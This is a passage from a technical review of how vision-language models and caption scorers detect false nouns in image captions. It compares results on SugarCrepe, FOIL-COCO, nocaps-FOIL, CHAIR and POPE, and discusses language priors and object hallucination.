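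"Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too" trains captioning models in two ways. Cap predicts each word from the image and the earlier words. CapPa does the same for a quarter of its training examples, but for the rest it predicts every word at once from the image alone. It has to rely on the image for those examples because it has no earlier words to continue.

On SugarCrepe, each captioning model chose the caption with the higher total log-probability, and each contrastive model chose the caption whose embedding was closer to the image's. The small models have image networks of the same size as one another, as do the large models.

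| Change to the caption | Cap, small | Contrastive, small | CapPa, large | Contrastive, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 91.1% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 95.7% |
| Replace an attribute | 88.3% | 84.6% | 90.1% | 84.3% |
| Replace a relation | 85.2% | 67.1% | 87.3% | 69.1% |
| Swap two objects | 79.3% | 61.0% | 82.1% | 65.0% |
| Swap two attributes | 88.7% | 65.5% | 88.4% | 68.0% |
| Add an object | 98.6% | 86.4% | 98.9% | 86.8% |
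| Add an attribute | 99.3% | 77.5% | 99.4% | 78.3% |

The captioning models did better on six of the seven kinds of change, often by 15 points or more. The exception was replacing an object, the change that defines a foil caption. On that task, the small CapPa model scored 90.0%, while OpenCLIP G/14, a much larger version of CLIP and the best contrastive model in the comparison, scored 96.7%.

Tschannen and colleagues explain that the way contrastive models learn suits them to detecting replaced objects. A contrastive model treats a caption much like a bag of words, so it detects when an object in the caption is missing from the image but often fails to detect how the objects are related. The table fits this explanation. The contrastive models do far better on replaced objects than on any other change, and are not far above chance when two objects trade places. The captioning models' accuracy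 on replaced objects is middling for them, higher than on relations and lower than on additions.

This explains the contrastive models' lead, but not why the captioning models missed 8% to 10% of replaced objects. Unlike a contrastive score, a captioning model's log-probability contains an explicit prior, so some of these mistakes could be cases like the cyclists and the dog.

One of the published examples looks like such a case. The true caption is "The model toys are positioned on the table", and the foil has "books" instead of "model toys". CapPa gave the true caption −54.6 and the foil −51.7, while CLIP chose correctly. Books are more common on tables than model toys, and the foil is also one word shorter, which raises its total. But without a score for each caption when the image is absent, we can't tell whether the prior caused the mistake.

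For a photograph of a bird, by contrast, CapPa preferred "A brown bird has a small yellow head" (−42.4) to the same sentence with "beak" (−46.2), although "beak" reads more naturally and CLIP chose it. The photograph evidently influenced CapPa's choice more than the wording did.

### An advantage that may come from punctuation

The examples also suggest that a prior can help the captioning model. In some of them, the true caption has no full stop and the false one does. The caption "Street signs on the corner of Gladys and Detroit" scored −28.6, while the false caption with "Chicago" and a full stop scored −53.8. In another pair, the false caption mentions fruit on a plate of meat and vegetables and also adds a capital letter and a full stop. The score drops from −27.3 to −148.6.

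Seven of the printed pairs have this mismatch, and the true caption leads by at least 23 in all of them. In the nine pairs where both captions end with a full stop and the model chose correctly, the lead is between about 3 and 21. Text attached to web images often lacks a full stop, so a model trained on it may give one a low probability. The examples can't show how common the mismatch is or how much the full stop contributes, because Tschannen and colleagues picked them by hand and the changes in wording also differ between the two groups. But the same mismatch appears in Lin and colleagues' sample of SugarCrepe's replaced objects, where the false caption changes a duck to a swan and adds a full stop.

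A difference in punctuation could be one of the cues that BLIP's prior picks up. A tester could check by removing the punctuation from all the captions and scoring them again. The balancing step that Hsieh and colleagues used for SugarCrepe wouldn't necessarily have removed this difference.

Other likelihood results make it less likely that the prior is a general obstacle to recognising replaced objects. *ConMe*, a 2024 benchmark paper, reports that on a SugarCrepe sample with 333 images for replaced objects, LLaVA-1.5 chose the right caption by perplexity 95.7% of the time and InstructBLIP 97.1%. These scores match those of the best contrastive models, although LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP differ from Cap and CapPa in size and training as well as in how they learned language.

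The method used to get a model's choice of caption affects the results more for some changes than for others. When an object was replaced, LLaVA-1.5's results differed by at most about one percentage point between three methods: comparing the captions' perplexity, having the model write its answer, and taking the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if the caption fitted. When a relation was replaced, the same three methods gave 86.0%, 95.0% and 76.0%.

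BLIP allows an even closer comparison, because a single model contains both a captioning part and a contrastive part. On VL-CheckList's objects, the captioning part scored 92.6% with the raw probability and 90.4% with the whole prior removed, while the contrastive part scored 90.6%. The captioning part's small advantage with the raw probability therefore seems to come from the wording of the captions, and the two parts are about equally good at telling from the image which object is present.

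Tschannen and colleagues could measure the prior directly, because they also trained a version of Cap without image input. They report that this text-only model scored between 83.7% and 98.8% on the four ARO tasks, and that Cap, with the image, scored 0.3 to 5.2 points higher. For SugarCrepe, they relied on the benchmark's claim that a model without images does no better than chance. Running the text-only model on SugarCrepe's replaced-object captions would have shown which foils its prior favoured and whether Cap accepted the same ones.

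### Keeping the caption and changing the image

The prior also disappears if the tester keeps one caption and changes the photograph. For two images, the difference between the scores is:

log P(text | image A) − log P(text | image B) = PMI(text, image A) − PMI(text, image B)

The caption is the same on both sides of the comparison, so P(text) cancels exactly, and nobody has to estimate it or choose α. A text-only baseline can't do better than chance, because it gives the caption the same score for both images.

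Suppose that, besides the cyclists approaching a bird, the tester has a similar photograph of cyclists approaching a dog. With invented scores, the four combinations are:

| | Caption with "bird" | Caption with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bird | −20.0 | −19.5 |
| Photograph of the dog | −23.0 | −18.0 |

In both rows, the model gives the "dog" caption the higher score, so it chooses the wrong caption for one of the two photographs and its accuracy is 50%. In each column, it gives the caption a higher score with the right photograph, so its accuracy at matching photographs to captions is 100%. The model's scores depend on the image, but its preference for "dog" hides this in the first test.

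*Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (Hu, Misra and van der Maaten, 2019) presents a test of this kind that complements COCO's captions. Each item has one caption and two similar images, and the system must select the image that fits the caption better. Captioning systems performed far worse than people on BISON, although standard measures of caption quality had suggested that they outperformed people.

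Lin and colleagues show how much the direction of the test can matter. They drew random sets of images and captions from BLIP's own training data and used the same raw scores in both directions:

| Number of pairs | Choose the caption, raw score | Choose the caption, α = 1 | Choose the image, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 37.1% | 71.7% | 93.1% |
| 5,000 | 25.1% | 50.9% | 84.4% |

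With 1,000 image-caption pairs, BLIP found the right image for a caption 93.1% of the time but the right caption for an image only 37.1% of the time. The scores contained information from the photographs, but differences between the captions' priors obscured it. Removing the prior recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

Lin and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that BLIP overrates common sentences. By their derivation, the raw score should be best on training data, since each caption is as common there as it was during training. But the design of the task gives another reason for the improvement. Each caption in the set belongs to exactly one image, so before seeing the image, every caption is equally likely to be the right one. Discarding the prior should therefore help even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

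Comparing a caption's probability across two images can also be biased. One photograph may raise the probability of both captions, for example because the model recognises the general scene more easily, and it then scores higher than the other photograph for each caption. Winoground's image score counts an item only if the model matches both captions to the right images. BLIP scored 21.5%, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.0%. The caption's prior cannot affect these scores, so something else must also keep these models from choosing correctly when captions differ only in word order.

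For a foil caption, this method requires a second photograph that closely resembles the first but contains the foil object. FOIL-COCO has no such photographs, and finding one for each foil would be much harder than replacing a noun. The correction with noise images is an easier version of the same idea. With α = 1, it measures how much better the real photograph supports a caption than a noise image does, then compares the results for the true caption and its foil.

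## How well do current models find the wrong noun?

Researchers now use FOIL-COCO mostly to test caption scorers, programs that rate how well a caption describes an image. Developers of captioning models can't pay people to rate every caption a new model writes, so they rely on these programs. A scorer should give a lower rating when a caption names an object that isn't in the picture, and researchers can test this with foil captions without human ratings.

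A scorer can agree with people's ratings and still miss a wrong noun. Gomes and colleagues trained BEiTScore on pairs of true and false captions, then on human ratings. When they left out the false captions, its rank correlation with one set of human ratings barely changed, from 78.8 to 78.3 (100 would be perfect). But the chance that it scored a random true caption from nocaps-FOIL above a random false one dropped from 88.8% to 75.5%. Some of this drop may reflect the loss of practice on similar material, since the training pairs included FOIL-COCO captions.

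### Three kinds of caption scorer

CLIPScore measures image-text similarity. It depends on the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers that CLIP produces for the image and the caption:

similarity = (image list · text list) ÷ (length of image list × length of text list)

PAC-S works in the same way, but uses a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on selected and synthetic image-caption pairs.

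Other scorers learn to predict human ratings. Polos learned from 131,000 judgements by 550 people. BEiTScore processes the image and caption together and returns a score between 0 and 1. The last stage of its training reduces the average distance between this score and the human rating.

The newest kind of metric uses a rating from a multimodal language model. FLEUR prompts the open model LLaVA-1.5 to rate a caption from 0.0 to 1.0. The written rating has only one decimal place, so a true caption and its foil can easily receive the same one. FLEUR therefore averages the ten possible digits in that place, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 8.0 and the score is 0.80.

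Inoue, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *DISCODE*, found that models often give too much probability to the digit 0, even for good captions. People's ratings of a caption tend to cluster around one value, so their scorer, also called DISCODE, combines the model's probabilities with a bell curve centred on the digit the model wrote:

new probability ∝ (model's probability)^(1/α) × (bell curve)^((1 − α)/α)

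At α = 0.5, this means squaring the model's probability and multiplying by the bell curve. With invented probabilities, the result is:

| | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 7.2 |
| After the correction | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 8.0 |

The published version varies α, so that the bell curve counts for more when the rating is near either end of the scale.

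Using the probabilities a model gives to each possible rating improves its agreement with people much more than correcting those probabilities does. Inoue and colleagues had LLaVA-Next-72B choose the better of two captions in a set where people had already picked a favourite. Its choices agreed with people's 61.6% of the time when based on the rating it wrote, 82.5% with FLEUR, which averages the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, and 83.6% with DISCODE, which also corrects the probabilities. Much of FLEUR's improvement over the written rating presumably comes from breaking ties.

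### Results on FOIL-COCO

*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) compared scorers by forced choice, measuring how often each gave the original caption a higher score than its foil. Inoue and colleagues report the same figures for PAC-S and FLEUR, so they evidently used the same protocol. The table combines the two comparisons. Reference captions are other people's descriptions of the same photograph, which some scorers receive as a guide.

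| Scorer | Method | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Shared phrases, no image | not applicable | 85.7% |
| BERTScore | Similarity between texts, no image | not applicable | 88.6% |
| CLIPScore, small | Image-text similarity | 87.2% | 91.0% |
| PAC-S, small | Image-text similarity | 89.9% | 93.7% |
| PAC-S, large | Image-text similarity | 91.9% | 95.3% |
| HICE-S | Similarity, including parts of the image | 93.1% | 96.4% |
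| Polos | Trained on human ratings | not applicable | 93.3% |
| DENEB, large | Trained on human ratings | not applicable | 95.4% |
| FLEUR | Rating from LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| G-VEval | Rating from GPT-4o | not reported | 97.8% |
| DISCODE | Rating from LLaVA-Next-72B | 98.2% | not reported |

Inoue and colleagues write that DISCODE beats all the other scorers they compared. But with four reference captions instead of one, G-VEval appears to reach 98.4%, which would put it slightly ahead.

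The similarity scorers fit Sarto and colleagues' conclusion that scorers need reference captions to detect objects that aren't in the image, but the multimodal language models don't. The conclusion is based on PAC-S and HICE-S, which lose between three and four points without references. FLEUR loses only half a point, and DISCODE without references does better than every scorer in the survey.

References also make FOIL-COCO easier because they let a scorer find the true caption by comparing texts, without using the photograph. The original noun always occurs in at least two captions of the photograph, so at least one reference caption still contains it. CIDEr and BERTScore never receive the image, yet they do about as well as the small version of CLIPScore, which receives the image but no references.

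Even without reference captions, a scorer can get many answers right from the wording alone, as the text-only tests of FOIL-COCO showed. Neither comparison includes a scorer that receives only the caption, so it is unclear how close to DISCODE's 98.2% its much larger language model could get without the photograph.

Small differences near the top of the table mean little because some foils are arguably true. A scorer's results can also vary considerably between selections of captions. Gomes and colleagues measured 91.2% for FLEUR on the FOIL-COCO items in VALSE, more than five points below its result in the table. BEiTScore reached 99.2% on those items, but it had trained on other captions from FOIL-COCO and could have learned which nouns are usually false.

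### Objects outside COCO's list

On nocaps-FOIL, which includes objects that COCO doesn't cover, Petryk and colleagues tested their tool ALOHa. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects that the caption mentions.
2. The program makes a second list of objects, from the reference captions and from an object detector that examines the image.
3. Another model measures how similar in meaning each object on the first list is to each object on the second.
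4. The program pairs the objects on the two lists one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. An object whose partner is not very similar to it is probably an error.

If a caption mentions a cyclist and a dog, and the second list contains "cyclist" and "bird", ALOHa would pair "cyclist" with "cyclist" and "dog" with "bird". The second pair would reveal the error only if the program scores the two words as different enough. This is a weakness on foil captions, because the designers chose false nouns similar to the true ones.

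The next table shows results on nocaps-FOIL from Gomes and colleagues' comparison. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. EXPERT is a multimodal language model trained specifically to rate captions. To compute average precision, the tester sorts all the captions from most to least suspicious, notes at each foil the share of captions so far that are foils, and averages these shares.

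| Scorer | Average precision | True against foil, any image | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHa | 69.3% | not reported | not reported |
| CLIPScore, large | 71.7% | 75.1% | 90.7% |
| PAC-S++, large | 77.5% | 81.0% | 95.7% |
| FLEUR | 86.8% | 88.7% | 97.2% |
| BEiTScore, large | 87.3% | 88.8% | 98.2% |
| VQAScore | 88.0% | 89.1% | 95.2% |
| EXPERT | 91.1% | 92.2% | 98.5% |

BEiTScore does far better than ALOHa and about as well as FLEUR, although it has 675 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and FLEUR has about 13 billion.

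Gomes and colleagues call the figures in the last column accuracy, but they must be forced-choice results. SPECS, another scorer in their comparison, has 97.0% accuracy but scores only 74.3% in the middle column. If half the captions are foils and a threshold classified 97% of all captions correctly, the score in the middle column would be at least 94%.

Like older models, current models do better at forced choice than at single judgement. The large version of CLIPScore ranks a true caption above its own foil 90.7% of the time, but above a random foil only 75.1% of the time. Multimodal language models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Someone who screens captions one at a time should expect more errors from EXPERT than its 98.5% score suggests.

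Gomes and colleagues also divide the results by how close the replaced objects are to COCO's categories:

| Scorer, forced choice | In COCO | Near COCO | Outside COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, large | 87.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| PAC-S++, large | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.1% |
| FLEUR | 96.3% | 97.9% | 96.2% |
| BEiTScore, large | 97.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| VQAScore | 95.9% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| EXPERT | 97.6% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
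| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 93.6% | 90.9% |

Only GPT-4o's accuracy falls by more than about a point from the first column to the last. The CLIP-based scorers do better on unfamiliar objects, perhaps because CLIP learned from web images with much more varied captions than COCO's.

These results also help address the concern that models may have seen FOIL-COCO's true captions in training and prefer them because they are familiar. Those captions are copied word for word from COCO, whose photographs and captions have been public since 2014, and Sarto and colleagues note that developers mostly tune learned scorers on COCO or similar data. If familiarity were raising scores, they should fall on nocaps-FOIL, whose captions come from another collection. But FLEUR scores 96.8% on FOIL-COCO and 97.2% on nocaps-FOIL, and the small version of CLIPScore scores 87.2% and 87.5%. Familiarity with COCO's captions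 is therefore unlikely to explain much of either model's score on FOIL-COCO. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the captions in nocaps are public too and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

The newest general-purpose chat model in any of these comparisons is GPT-4o, from 2024, so the comparisons don't show how well the leading multimodal models of 2026 would do.

### Pointing to the wrong word

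A rating tells a user that something may be wrong with a caption but not which word to change. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, developed a way to find the wrong word with an ordinary CLIP model, without training it further. As CLIP's text network processes a caption, it gives each word a series of weights, called attention, that control how much the word contributes to the result. The method uses these weights:

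1. Compute CLIP's similarity score for the image and the caption.
2. For each attention weight in the last three layers of the text network, calculate the gradient, which shows whether a slightly larger weight would raise or lower the score.
3. Multiply each gradient by its weight, and average the results over the three layers and their parallel parts.
4. Read off one number for each word. A negative number means that the word pulls the caption away from the image.
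5. Choose the word with the lowest number.

Earlier methods of this kind discarded the negative values, because their purpose was to show which words matched the image. Nam and colleagues kept these values as signs of a mismatch. They also tried removing each word in turn and choosing the one whose removal raised the score most. This was about ten times slower than the gradient method and found the wrong word in 56.6% of nocaps-FOIL captions, compared with 71.6% for the gradient method.

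Gomes and colleagues had a different aim in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework*, which they published a year before BEiTScore. They wanted to limit how often the program flags a correct word. It works in two parts, and the first gives each word an error score:

1. Hide a random selection of the caption's nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers from CLIP, and hide random parts of the image.
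2. Measure how much the similarity score changes when these words are hidden, averaged over several versions of the image.
3. Repeat this with other selections of words.
4. For each word, average the changes over all the selections that included it.

Suppose the caption is "A man on a bicycle rides towards a dog", and the animal in the photograph is a bird. With invented numbers, four rounds might go as follows:

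| Words hidden | Change in similarity |
|---|---|
| dog, rides | +0.05 |
| dog, bicycle | +0.01 |
| man, rides | −0.02 |
| man, bicycle | −0.06 |

The average is +0.03 for "dog", +0.015 for "rides", −0.025 for "bicycle" and −0.04 for "man". Hiding "dog" raises the similarity most, so that word is the most likely error.

In the second part, the program flags every word whose error score is above a threshold. The user first chooses the largest share of flagged words that may be correct, for example 20%. For each possible threshold, the program measures this share on captions with known errors and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the lowest threshold for which the result is within the user's limit at that threshold and at all higher ones. The user can also choose how likely the limit is to hold on new captions, but this guarantee applies only if those captions resemble the ones used to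 set the threshold.

The method's actual rate stayed close to the chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, the small version's rate was 20.2% on FOIL-COCO and 18.6% on nocaps-FOIL, even though the threshold was set using only FOIL-COCO captions. On FOIL-COCO's test captions, the rate exceeded the tolerance at all nine levels tried, but never by more than 0.3 percentage points.

The methods found the wrong word in these shares of foil captions:

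| Method | FOIL-COCO | nocaps-FOIL | In COCO | Near COCO | Outside COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 79.0% | 14.4% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 12.2% |
| ALOHa | 40.0% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 47.3% | 48.8% |
| Gradients, small CLIP | 73.2% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 59.7% | 63.2% |
| Gradients, large CLIP | 83.6% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Hiding words, small CLIP | 40.2% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 56.3% | 52.6% |
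| Hiding words, large CLIP | 51.4% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 63.0% | 56.2% |

ALOHa's overall result on nocaps-FOIL is lower than its result for each of the three groups. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so the figures may contain an error, or the groups may not cover the whole set.

CHAIR again does well only with COCO's own object names. The gradient method doesn't depend on a list of names and is the most accurate on both datasets. It leads the word-hiding method partly because it always picks a word, while the word-hiding method can leave a caption unflagged. When Gomes and colleagues raised the tolerance from 20% to 50%, the small version's accuracy on FOIL-COCO rose from 40.2% to 48.8%, still far below the gradient method's 73.2%.

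The gradient method scores 83.6%, far above the 33.7% of the best early system, HieCoAtt, but below people's 97%. It always names a word, so it marks one as wrong even when the caption is true. In Nam and colleagues' examples of true captions, it chose the full stop in one and "medium" in another.

### Nouns compared with other words

A noun is usually the easiest word to check against an image, but not for every kind of scorer. Gomes and colleagues tested scorers on SugarCrepe, with these results when one part of the caption changes:

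| Scorer | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, large | 96.2% | 84.9% | 70.8% |
| PAC-S++, large | 97.8% | 87.4% | 77.3% |
| BEiTScore, large | 93.8% | 89.0% | 85.9% |
| VQAScore | 97.6% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| FLEUR | 91.0% | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| EXPERT | 89.7% | 95.6% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| People | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The similarity scorers are very good with objects and much worse with relations, as in earlier tests of contrastive models. FLEUR and EXPERT are more even across the two, but they miss more false objects than CLIPScore does. On nocaps-FOIL, they outscored CLIPScore by at least six points. They may have benefited there from wording that made the foils less plausible, a cue that SugarCrepe's designers tried to remove. But VQAScore also uses a language model, and its score rose from 95.2% on nocaps-FOIL to 97.6% on SugarCrepe's objects,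 so wording can't be the whole explanation.

GPT-4o's score of 61.3% on objects probably understates how well it recognizes them, because the much older LLaVA-1.5 had scored about 95% on a sample of the same task. Tied ratings may be one cause. In another of Gomes and colleagues' tests, the error came after the first 77 tokens of a long caption, which is CLIP's limit. CLIPScore therefore gave both captions the same score, and its accuracy was 0.0%, so Gomes and colleagues must have counted ties as errors. GPT-4o would lose points in the same way if it gave both captions the same coarse rating, such as 0.9.

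In September 2026, Gandhi and colleagues examined how the rest of a caption affects whether a model notices one false element. They built captions with up to 12 elements from 5,000 photographs for which people had already listed the objects, their attributes and the relations between them, so they knew how many of each type a caption contained. For example, the caption "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room ..." has three objects, one attribute and one relation. For each true caption, they made four foils that each changed one element of the same type, such as "sofa" to "chair", and tested whether a model scored the true caption highest of the five.

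Gandhi and colleagues tested seven models, including versions of CLIP, two models trained to combine the parts of a scene, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a large model from 2026 that compares images with texts. Across the different types of model, the more objects a caption named, the worse the models were at noticing a false one. Attributes and relations also became harder to check mainly as their own number grew. Adding elements of other types mostly helped. The researchers suggest that these give the model useful context, as when "dark brown" helps to identify the sofa.

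They also tested whether the difficulty comes from having to combine everything in one sentence. For this, they split each caption into simple statements, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and paired each statement with a false version. They then compared two results:

gap = share of captions with every simple pair correct − share with the full caption ranked above all its foils

The gap was consistently positive, so combining the elements makes the task harder, but it explained only part of the decline in longer captions. The gap may understate this effect because the full-caption task is easier to pass by guessing. With five elements, a model that guessed would get all five simple pairs right about 3% of the time, but would rank the full caption first about 17% of the time.

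COCO's captions average about ten words and name few objects, so results on FOIL-COCO are weak evidence about long descriptions. On Gomes and colleagues' long captions, which contain several kinds of error, EXPERT scored the true caption above its own foil 94.3% of the time. But it scored a random true caption above a random foil only 70.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% on nocaps-FOIL.

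## Do models that catch a false noun also avoid writing or repeating one?

Checking a finished caption and choosing the next word of a new one are different tasks, so a model can do one well and the other badly.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with no clock. After the words "on the wall hangs a", a model may give "clock" the highest probability because that word often comes next. If someone asks the same model whether the image contains a clock, it only has to answer "yes" or "no", and the question names the object to look for.

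Writing a description also gives a model more chances to name something false. If each noun has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a description with ten nouns has a 40% chance of containing at least one false noun (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Conversely, a model that writes only "a room with some furniture" never names an absent object, but it might still accept a caption that mentions an absent clock.

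### Counting false objects in written captions

The usual measure for writing is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = number of hallucinated objects ÷ number of all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = number of captions with a hallucinated object ÷ number of all captions

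Suppose a model captions two photographs. It describes the first as "A man on a bicycle rides past a bird and a dog", but there is no dog. Its caption for the second, "A cat sleeps on a couch", is correct. The captions mention six objects and one is false, so CHAIRi is 1/6, or 16.7%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIRs is 50%. If the first caption also mentioned a bench that wasn't there, CHAIRi would rise to 2/7, or 28.6%, while CHAIRs would stay at 50%.

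CHAIR combines COCO's object labels with the captions people wrote for the photograph to determine which objects are present. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of the two made hallucination rates too high, because the program counted objects that were in the photograph as hallucinated.

Neither version of CHAIR penalises a model for leaving objects out, so short or vague captions tend to score well. Researchers therefore often also report F1, which combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

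Rohrbach and colleagues also looked for the source of the false nouns by comparing the captioning models' mistakes with the predictions of an image model and a language model. If the image model also detects a dog that isn't there, the captioning model probably misread the photograph. If the language model expects "dog" after the preceding words, those words probably prompted the noun. They found that the models that hallucinated more tended to make errors of the second kind. Both causes can also act together, as when a blurred shape looks like a dog and the preceding words make "dog" likely.

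### Asking about one object at a time

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether a model can judge if an object is in an image. It asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and half of them are about absent objects. According to *ESC* (2026), it has three sets of questions that differ in how the absent objects are chosen, and each set asks six questions about each of the same 500 COCO photographs, for 9,000 questions in all.

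The first set uses absent objects chosen at random, the second uses the most common absent objects, and the third, called adversarial, uses absent objects that often occur with something in the photograph. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis when the image shows a snowboard. A model that relies on typical scenes will tend to answer yes, just as it might accept a plausible foil. But POPE gives the model a single object rather than a sentence, so there is no other wording to check.

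POPE scores also depend on how the tester reads the answer. One method searches the model's written reply for "yes" or "no", and others use the probabilities of particular tokens. Two papers may therefore report different scores for the same model.

### The same models, judging and writing

The most direct comparison is to ask a model about its own mistakes. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall, though the image contained no clock. When asked whether there was a clock in the image, it correctly answered no.

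The paper tests this by asking the same model whether each hallucinated object in its captions is in the image, removing the objects it rejects, and computing CHAIR again. Suppose a model mentions 100 objects, 15 of them false, and rejects 9 of those 15 when asked. Removing them leaves 6 false objects among 91, and CHAIRi falls from 15% to 6.6%. The paper reports that models are more accurate when they check an object than when they write freely.

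For those rejected objects, the image influenced the model's answer but did not keep the false noun out of the caption. But the test asks only about false objects, so a model that said no to every question would appear to correct itself perfectly. Asking about the correctly named objects too would show how many true nouns the check would remove.

*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on POPE and CHAIR. In its method, a model first lists the objects in the top, bottom, left and right of the image. As the model writes, it proposes several versions of each sentence, and the program keeps the best one based on how well it matches the list and its CLIP similarity score. The baseline uses the CLIP score alone.

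The method improved both judging and writing in every model. Overall POPE accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, and CHAIRs fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Across models, though, better judging did not go with better writing, as Llama 3.2 Vision had the highest POPE accuracy and the worst CHAIR scores.

Part of the explanation is that POPE's accuracy combines two skills, accepting objects that are present and rejecting objects that are absent. Only the second resembles catching a false noun. Gao and colleagues don't report the two separately, but their accuracy and F1 scores determine both. If a is the share of present objects that a model accepts and b the share of absent ones, then on a test with equal numbers of each:

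accuracy = (a + 1 − b) ÷ 2

F1 = 2a ÷ (1 + a + b)

Solving these for the adversarial questions gives the two middle columns of this table, which shows the models with Gao and colleagues' method:

| Model | POPE accuracy, all questions | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 84.5% | 70% | 3% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 84.1% | 79% | 14% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
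| Llama 3.2 Vision | 86.6% | 91% | 25% | 22.2% | 8.9% |

The models that accepted more absent objects also wrote more of them. But three models can rank the same way on both measures by chance, and the order for CHAIRs was different with the baseline method. The sizes of the differences are more informative. Llama accepted absent objects about eight times as often as Qwen, yet the share of its captions with a false object was less than two points higher. How often a model accepts a suggested object that is absent seems to have little effect on how often it writes one in its own captions.

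Qwen's low figures may also reflect caution, since it rejected about 30% of the objects that were in the images. To separate caution from recognition, a tester would need to use the same objects for both measures. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) took a step towards this in *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, where they adapted POPE to written captions and used GPT-4o as the evaluator.

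### How often current models write false objects

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, asked five models to describe each of 500 COCO photographs in detail. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they scored as follows:

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra (2023) | 53.0% | 15.9% | 72.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 51.6% | 15.2% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | 30.6% | 9.8% | 69.4% |
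| InternVL3.5 (2025) | 31.6% | 8.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | 24.8% | 8.0% | 74.6% |

Qwen3-VL wrote a false object in about a quarter of its descriptions, half as often as LLaVA-1.5. Its F1 score was no higher, though, which suggests it also named fewer of the objects that were present. Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from naming fewer objects. All these models have seven or eight billion parameters, so the figures don't show how often the largest models of 2026 name false objects.

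A false noun in a quarter of descriptions is a high rate compared with the error rate of the best caption scorers, which choose the true caption over its foil more than 95% of the time. The two figures measure different things, because a detailed description names several objects, while a scorer chooses between two captions, exactly one of which is wrong. Even so, a model that does well on foil captions may often write false nouns itself.

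### Attention to the image is not a reliable sign

If a false noun comes from the language prior, we might expect the model to use the image less when writing it. Earlier researchers examined models' attention weights and found more attention on the image for words naming real objects than for words naming hallucinated ones.

Zohrabi and colleagues show that this average is misleading. Attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late. When they compared words at the same position in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, the hallucinated objects had as much attention on the image as the real ones, and often more. These invented numbers show how the two results can fit together:

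| | Attention early in the description | Attention late in the description | Share of mentions that are early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.50 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.52 | 0.22 | 20% | 0.28 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones both early and late in the caption, but less on average, because most of them come late, when attention is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

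Repetition has a similar effect. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and they tend to repeat real objects but mention false ones only once. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and false objects largely disappeared.

These results count against the idea that a model writes a false noun because it has stopped attending to the image. They don't show that the image supported the noun, because some parts of an image attract a lot of attention without providing useful information.

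### Catching a false noun while writing

If a model's internal signals differ between real and false objects, a second program could use them to correct the caption. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) uses a small verifier to check each object as the model names it. If there is a high risk that the object is false, the program goes back, blocks the object and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there. This reduced CHAIRi by 37.0% and CHAIRs by 30.4% without shortening the captions.

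HaloProbe, Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, combines two estimates of the probability that an object is real. The first, f, depends on internal signals such as attention and confidence, and the second, g, on the word's position and how often the object occurs in the caption:

probability that the object is real = fg ÷ [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

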